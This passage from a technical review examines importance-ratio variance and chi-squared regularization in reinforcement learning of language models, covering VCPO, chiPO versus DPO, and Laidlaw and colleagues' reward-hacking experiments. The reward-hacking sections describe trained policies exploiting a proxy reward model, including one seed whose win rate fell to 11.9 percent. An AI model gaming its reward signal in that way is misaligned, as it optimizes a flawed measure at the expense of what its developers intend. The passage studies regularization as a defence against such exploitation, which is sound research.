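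The square root comes from a rule of thumb that adaptive optimizers can usually increase their step size with the square root of the batch size. If 63 responses in a batch of 64 have a ratio of 1 and the last has a ratio of 64, the effective sample size is 3.9 and the step shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

This adds a bias of its own, because the step size depends on the same responses as the gradient. Batches that contain a rare response with a large ratio get smaller steps, so over many batches these responses count for less than they should. A fixed reduction in the learning rate would avoid this bias, but it makes every update smaller. When Huang and colleagues cut the rate tenfold, training became more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

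The full method, variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), also chooses the reward baseline that minimizes the variance of the weighted gradient. This baseline gives most weight to responses with large ratios and large gradients. Computing it adds 19 percent to the time per step. The step-size rule and the baseline each improved stability when tested separately, and the combination worked best.

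With Qwen2.5-7B, VCPO matched training with an up-to-date sampler at a lower cost:

| Task | Response limit (tokens) | Lag (updates) | Accuracy, up-to-date sampler | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, up-to-date sampler | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic | 2,048 | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 with tools | 12,288 | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

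Training also remained stable in a stress test at a lag of 128 updates. In the runs that collapsed, the effective sample size fell before KL jumped and accuracy dropped. Huang and colleagues conclude that noisy updates cause the collapse. The timing fits that explanation, but effective sample size and KL both measure the distance between sampler and learner, so the fall in effective sample size could be an earlier sign of the same drift. The success of smaller steps fits both explanations, since they reduce drift as well as noise.

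### Does the variance grow exponentially with length?

The product rule implies exponential growth with length if the learner and sampler differ at a steady rate along the response. Engine mismatch could well produce such a steady difference, because rounding differences can affect any token. A direct test would hold the two models fixed and measure the variance of $W$ at several lengths.

Most of the papers assert the growth without measuring it. Shen and colleagues state that the variance grows exponentially, but their experiments track reward, accuracy, KL and entropy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* says that the product of ratios scales exponentially, but it plots $D$, which is not a variance. Zheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues cite the high variance of whole-response ratios as a reason to avoid or clip them, but they don't measure it either.

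Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked the sequence ratios in *Advantage Matching*. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on responses of up to 3,072 tokens, sampled from a vLLM copy of the learner, and plotted the smallest, average and largest ratios during training. The true average is one however much the learner and sampler differ, but the observed average departed from one. They interpret this as a sign of mismatch between the learner and sampler. A persistent departure instead means that the batches missed rare responses with large ratios, or that the recorded probabilities were wrong. In the first case, the observed range also understates the variance.

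Do and colleagues add that the ratio usually falls with length and that this should encourage shorter answers. A typical ratio does fall with length, but the average ratio stays at one. In their experiments, average responses shrank from about 1,000 tokens to 700 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but grew from about 500 to 1,000 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Huang and colleagues come closest to comparing different response lengths. With an up-to-date sampler, so that only the engines differed, the effective sample size for Qwen2.5-7B was 1.0 times the batch size when responses were limited to 2,048 tokens and 0.55 times the batch size when the limit was 12,288. The second figure corresponds to a χ² of about 0.8.

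These two numbers are not enough to tell whether the growth is exponential or linear. If responses fill the limit, working back from 0.55 gives 0.91 at 2,048 tokens under exponential growth and 0.88 under linear growth. Both are below the measured 1.0, and the tasks and hardware also differed between the two measurements. At this level of mismatch, $1 + \chi^2$ would take about 20,000 tokens to grow by a factor of $e$, so even an exponential curve would look almost straight at the lengths in these experiments. If the same exponential rate continued, the effective sample size would be about 20 percent of the batch at 32,768 tokens and less than 1 percent at 100,000.

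In the MATH-500 run with truncated ratios, the effective sample size declined and then collapsed during training. The length limit stayed at 2,048 tokens, so the collapse points mainly to growing differences at individual tokens rather than to length. When those differences are small, a tenfold increase in the token-level χ² has about the same effect as making responses ten times as long.

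## Chi-squared regularization of language models: guarantees, implementation and results

A χ² penalty limits how far a model drifts from the reference model, which is usually much farther than it drifts from a recent sampler. Huang and colleagues (the group that wrote *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, not the VCPO group) and Laidlaw and colleagues both tried such penalties on language models. Both treat the whole response as a single action, so their penalties use the sequence ratio $L_T$.

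### From DPO to χPO

χPO, short for χ²-preference optimization, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If we read that relation backward, any policy implies a reward for each response, $\beta \log L_T$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences gives the probability that people prefer response $y_+$ to $y_-$ as $\sigma(r(y_+) - r(y_-))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The constant cancels in the difference, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

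The same step fails for a pure χ² penalty, because the optimal policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and a zero probability doesn't reveal how bad the response is. Huang and colleagues therefore penalize the sum of KL and half of χ². The implied reward is then $\beta\,\phi(L_T)$ plus a constant, with the link function

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z .$$

DPO uses $\phi(z) = \log z$, so the code changes by one line. The weight on the logarithm can be any number between zero and one without affecting the guarantee.

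Suppose the labels imply that one response is better than another by a reward of 1, and $\beta = 0.05$. Their link values must then differ by $1/0.05 = 20$. If the worse response has a ratio of 1, DPO must make the better one $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the reference model. χPO must make it only about 18 times as likely, because the worse response's link value is 1 and $18.1 + \log 18.1 \approx 21$.

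### What the guarantee requires

Let $C^*$ be the mean ratio $1 + \chi^2$ of a comparator, which is any policy we would like the trained model to match. With $\beta$ tuned to the comparator, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's true reward falls short of the comparator's by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^* \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

$n$ is the number of labeled pairs, $R$ the largest possible reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies under consideration, and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. $V$ is the largest difference between the implied rewards of two responses under any of these policies.

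In the proof, the χ² penalty limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting errors in the learned reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error of that reward on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on another policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is that policy's mean ratio. The policy could therefore gain up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ from errors, but its penalty is about $\beta C$. The gain minus the penalty is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however large $C$ is, so the final bound depends on the comparator's ratio and not on the trained policy's. A KL penalty grows too slowly to cancel the gain.

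Huang and colleagues give an example with one prompt and four possible responses. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe response, which has a true reward of ½. Two rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of labeled pairs. One of them has reward 1, while the other and the remaining response have reward 0. With $n = 1{,}000$, there is a 13.5 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then rate the wrong one highest. If it does, the optimal policy under a KL penalty earns at least 0.030 less than always giving the safe response, whichever $\beta$ we choose. With the mixed penalty at $\beta = 0.05$, this shortfall is 0.003. In a version with two prompts, the shortfall under KL shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

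For the coin model at 1,000 tokens, $C^*$ is about 21,000. Matching this model to a given accuracy takes about 21,000 times as many comparisons as matching the reference model, and about 2,500 times as many as matching best-of-16 sampling. If we set $\beta$ without knowing $C^*$, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of $C^*$.

If the reward is the share of heads, the coin model's mean ratio is larger than it needs to be. The coin model averages 550 heads in 1,000 symbols, but a policy that reweights whole strings by their number of heads can reach the same average with a mean ratio of about 370. The guarantee covers all comparators, so it can be applied with this policy instead. At 10,000 symbols, though, every policy that averages 55 percent heads has a mean ratio of at least $e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$, because the coin model has the lowest KL of any such policy.

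A comparator that only filters the reference model's responses avoids this growth with output length, because its mean probability ratio to the reference model is one over the pass rate at any length. The amount of data needed then depends on how rarely the reference model succeeds.

Length also affects $V$. If the policy class contains the coin model, an all-heads string has a ratio of $1.1^{1000}$, so $V$ is at least $10^{40}$ at $\beta = 0.05$ and the guarantee is useless for every comparator. Huang and colleagues note that one could in principle remove such policies from the class beforehand. Since that is hard in practice, they clip the difference between the two implied rewards to $[-2R, 2R]$.

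The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee that depends only on one comparator's ratio. Their iterative version of χPO needs the reference model to cover a good reply to every competing policy.

### The bounded ratio of the optimum

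The best policy under the penalty cannot have an exploding χ². The ratio averages one under the reference model, so at least one response has a ratio of at most 1 and a link value of at most 1. Rewards differ by no more than $R$, so link values differ by no more than $R/\beta$. Every response therefore satisfies

$$L_T + \log L_T \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad L_T \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta} .$$

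This is a version, with explicit constants, of a bound that Huang and colleagues prove. Under a KL penalty, the corresponding limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. Neither limit depends on the number of tokens, so under the χ² penalty the optimal policy's χ² is at most $R/\beta$ whether responses have ten tokens or ten thousand. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this maximum is 20.

A mean ratio of at most 21 also limits the KL of the whole response to $\log 21$, or 3.0 nats. At 10,000 symbols, no policy within this limit can average more than 51.2 percent heads. The optimal policy avoids exponential growth in the divergence by omitting small biases that persist through the text, and it uses the 3 nats for changes that earn more reward.

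Gradient training may not find this policy. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains it, but a neural network that learns to favor certain words in one response will probably favor them in others. Such a network can have a much higher χ² than the optimal policy, and the penalty must then reduce it using gradients from very large probability ratios.

### Large ratios in the loss

A typical 10,000-symbol string from the coin model has a log-ratio of 50. For such a response, $\phi$ in the χPO loss is $e^{50} + 50$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The effect depends on whether people preferred the response.

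If a response has a log-ratio of 50 and annotators preferred it, the sigmoid is already at one and the gradient vanishes. If they preferred the other response, the gradient with respect to the log-ratio is $\beta(e^{50} + 1)$, or about $3 \times 10^{20}$ at $\beta = 0.05$. Clipping the difference in implied rewards keeps training numerically stable by setting this gradient to zero, but the pair then no longer corrects the policy for making a bad response vastly too likely.

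Huang and colleagues found that the ratios could destabilize training, so their experiments use a different link function:

$$\tilde\phi(z) = \exp\big(\mathrm{clip}_{[-88,\,20]}(\alpha \log z)\big) + \gamma \log z .$$

The hyperparameter search covered $\alpha$ values of ¼ and 1 and $\gamma$ values of 0.1 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the exponential reaches its cap at a log-ratio of 20. Beyond that point, only $\gamma \log z$ still has a gradient, so the loss behaves like a weighted DPO loss. With $\alpha = ¼$, the exponential grows much more slowly and reaches the cap at a log-ratio of 80.

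| Log-ratio | DPO | χPO in theory | Implemented, $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ | Implemented, $\alpha = ¼$, $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −5.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 23 | 23 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 20 | $4.9 \times 10^8$ | $4.9 \times 10^8$ | 150 |
| 50 | 50 | $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ | $4.9 \times 10^8$ | 270,000 |

The top row is the usual case for this method's training data, because the theory assumes that the labeled responses come from the reference model. A response of 10,000 coin symbols from that model typically has a log-ratio of −50. At that value the ratio is practically zero, and χPO's link function equals DPO's. So if the policy has drifted in an unstructured way, the χ² term may have no effect on most long responses in the data.

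For training with a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues propose a smoother remedy. They replace the ratio in the penalty with

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta\pi} = \frac{L_T}{1 + \eta L_T},$$

which cannot exceed $1/\eta$. The resulting guarantee does not involve $V$. It allows $\eta$ up to $\beta/(8R)$, and at that value the largest possible penalty on a response is $8R$, eight times the largest reward. The cap is therefore high enough to deter drift while keeping the numbers finite. If every sampled response is far beyond the cap, however, all of them receive almost the same penalty and the policy gets no signal about which way to return. The theorem puts such failures of optimization into a separate error term, which it does not bound.

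### The summarization test

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. The reference model was Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, after fine-tuning on summaries. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summary beat the one in the dataset, on 512 posts. The table shows win rates in percent, with standard errors over three seeds:

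| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO | Order of χPO's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 1.25 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1.25 |

At the usual DPO setting, $\beta = 0.05$ and one epoch, DPO and χPO are nearly tied. DPO gets worse with more training or a weaker penalty, and at $\beta = 0.005$ after four epochs it almost never wins. χPO's win rate stays near 50 percent. χPO also stays much closer to the reference model in KL than DPO does at the same $\beta$.

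The right-hand column matters because most of these results may not be for χ². The paper's list of settings gives $\alpha$ as 1.25 or 2.00, although the text allows only ¼ and 1. The numbers match if the list gives $1 + \alpha$, the order of the divergence. If so, only one row of the table is for χ², which has order 2. The other five, including the most striking one, are for a weaker divergence between KL and χ².

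For a reward range of 1 and $\beta = 0.005$, a χ² penalty limits the optimal ratio to about 200, the order-1.25 link limits it to about 1.6 billion, and KL would allow $e^{200}$. The weaker order-1.25 divergence also grows more slowly with length than χ². The average of $L_T^{1.25}$ under the reference model, which replaces $1 + \chi^2$, is 4.8 for 1,000 coin symbols and 6 million for 10,000. Huang and colleagues say their method of proof would give a similar guarantee for this divergence, with a somewhat slower rate, but they do not write out the analysis.

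χPO also had an advantage in tuning, since Huang and colleagues searched over $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for it, while DPO had no such extra parameters. The best χPO result is less than one point above the best DPO result. So the experiment is good evidence that the modified link protects against a poorly chosen $\beta$ or too many epochs, and weak evidence that it gives a better model when both methods are well tuned.

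Responses had at most 200 tokens. The coin model's χ² is only 6.3 at that length, so the test did not cover lengths at which a small drift per token produces a very large χ².

### A bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues reach χ² from another direction. They define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. Their base policy corresponds to the reference model here. If $r$ is the correlation, and we measure each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference model, then

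$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\Big).$$

The proof subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1 - r^2$ under the reference model, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the remainder's average can change under another policy.

Taking the square root slows the growth of χ² with output length but doesn't stop it. Suppose the proxy reward is the number of heads. The 1,000-symbol coin model raises this reward by 3.16 standard deviations, but $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 145. If the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.5, the bound guarantees only that the true reward doesn't fall by more than 244 standard deviations. The correlation would have to exceed 0.9997 to guarantee any improvement.

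Best-of-16 sampling needs a much lower correlation than the coin model. If the proxy reward is normally distributed, best-of-16 raises it by 1.77 standard deviations and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 2.7, so a correlation above 0.76 is enough. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that a learned reward whose mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance has a correlation of at least $1 - \epsilon$. An error below 24 percent of that variance is therefore enough for best-of-16, while the coin model would need an error of about 0.02 percent.

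For a single prompt, we can find a policy that is guaranteed to improve the true reward, however long the outputs are. One such policy has a probability ratio to the reference policy of $1 + cz$, where $z$ is the standardized proxy reward and $c > 0$ is small enough to keep every ratio positive. Then $\chi^2 = c^2$, the proxy gain is $c$, and the guaranteed gain in true reward is $c\,(1 - \sqrt{1-r^2})/r$. With $r = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, the guaranteed gain is 0.08 standard deviations.

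This can fail over many prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. In these cases, part of the proxy reward's variation comes from the starting state, which for a language model is the prompt. The policy cannot change the prompt, but this variation still affects the standard deviation and the correlation.

### The loss in the language-model experiments

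The theorem suggests penalizing $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues instead add a term to the PPO loss for each sampled response:

$$\lambda\Big(L_T + \frac{1}{L_T} - 2\Big) \ \text{ for } \chi^2, \qquad \lambda\Big(\log L_T + \frac{1}{L_T} - 1\Big) \ \text{ for KL}.$$

Both have the right average value, since $1/L_T$ averages one under the trained model. Their gradients are a different matter, as they were for the single-sample KL estimators. On fresh samples, differentiating the χ² loss gives an average of

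$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(L_T - \frac{1}{L_T}\Big)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first part follows from $\nabla\chi^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_T \nabla \log \pi]$. In the second part, the factor $1/L_T$ turns the average over the trained model into one over the reference model, where $-\nabla\log\pi$ averages to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. The two parts are almost equal near the reference model and add up to the gradient of χ², but far from the reference model χ² has half its intended weight.

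The KL loss is the k3 estimator for whole responses, so in training it penalizes only the swapped divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. The experiment therefore compares the swapped KL alone with the swapped KL plus half of χ². It does not test χ² against $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the penalty that reinforcement learning from human feedback is supposed to use.

The swapped KL is especially weak against reward hacking because it mainly penalizes the policy for giving low probability to responses the reference model tends to write. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion bad response with a faulty reward of 1, the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ writes the bad response a third of the time. The swapped KL is only $-\log(1-p)$ when the policy writes that response with probability $p$, so at the same $\beta$ the optimal policy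 writes it 95% of the time. χ² may therefore do better in these experiments partly because the baseline is weak.

### Results on reward hacking

The policy was Pythia-1.4B after supervised fine-tuning, and the data came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with preference labels. A small reward model based on Pythia-70M served as the proxy. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy trained on this model for long enough could exploit it too.

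The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with the standard deviation. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty ended at 9.16.

| Coefficient $\lambda$ | χ² loss | KL loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
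| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

The best χ² result, 16.94, is only slightly above the best KL result, 16.81. However, the χ² loss improved on the starting policy at five coefficients, spanning a factor of 100, while the KL loss did so at only two.

χ² was also more reliable from seed to seed. GPT-4o-mini compared the responses of the best models with those of the starting policy. With χ², the win rate was between 52.0 and 54.0 percent on all five seeds, with a median of 52.8. With KL the median was 51.5, but one seed fell to 11.9 percent because the policy had learned to exploit the proxy.

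Laidlaw and colleagues do not state how long the responses were, and they define the ratio for the whole response. That definition fits poorly with one row of the table, where the χ² loss at $\lambda = 0.00008$ did no better than training without a penalty. By the argument used for χPO's optimum, this loss should limit the optimal ratio to $1 + R/\lambda$. Even if the proxy reward spans 100 units, the log-ratio of a whole response then cannot exceed about 14, which seems too small for a collapse as deep as the unpenalized one. The result would be easier to explain if the code applied the formula to single tokens, where the ratios are much smaller, or if the optimizer capped the size of each gradient step.

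Neither this experiment nor the χPO test involved long chains of reasoning. The R²VPO experiments did use competition mathematics, but with a penalty on single-token ratios.

### Experiments outside language

The other four environments simulate traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a robot watering tomatoes on a small grid. In these, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. They cannot compute the ratio of these measures directly, so they train a classifier to estimate its logarithm.

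Exponentiating the classifier's output made training unstable, so they clip the resulting penalty. When they removed the clip, training ended in numerical errors. Within an environment, making the clipping level ten times higher or lower hardly changed the results. They also discard the top and bottom 1 percent of ratios when estimating χ². They describe this as important for stability but report no run without it.

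χ² gave the best true reward in three of the four environments. The clearest case was the tomato grid, where it scored 9.17 and KL at most 7.62. In the pandemic simulation, KL on the states visited did best, with −10.24 against −10.68 for χ². In two environments, a penalty on the choice of action in each state barely improved on the base policy or did not improve on it at all, whichever divergence it used.

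### Online training with a mixed penalty

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the mixed penalty to a model that keeps collecting new comparisons as it learns. It proves for a broad class of divergences that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$. A second algorithm is more likely to sample responses whose probability would change most if the reward estimate changed, and its shortfall after $T$ rounds is of order $1/T$.

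Wu and colleagues show that the divergence-dependent constants in the bounds are smaller for KL plus χ² than for KL alone. For the first algorithm, the constant is 1 for KL and the largest value of $1/(1 + 2L)$ over all responses for KL plus χ², where $L$ is the response's ratio. The latter is close to 1 if the policy makes any response far less likely than the reference model does, so the advantage can be negligible. For the second algorithm, the constant is the average of $L/(1+2L)$ under the reference model. It is at most one third because the function is concave and $L$ averages 1.

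In simulations, KL plus χ² also led to a smaller shortfall than KL alone. But Wu and colleagues measure each shortfall against the best possible value of the objective with that same penalty. A stronger penalty keeps the best policy closer to the reference model, which makes that policy easier to approach. A smaller shortfall therefore does not mean a higher reward.

The simulations used ten fixed actions and no text. For language models, Wu and colleagues suggest sampling one token at a time by extending a method designed for KL. This is difficult with χ² because the best distribution for the next token depends on the ratio of the whole prefix.
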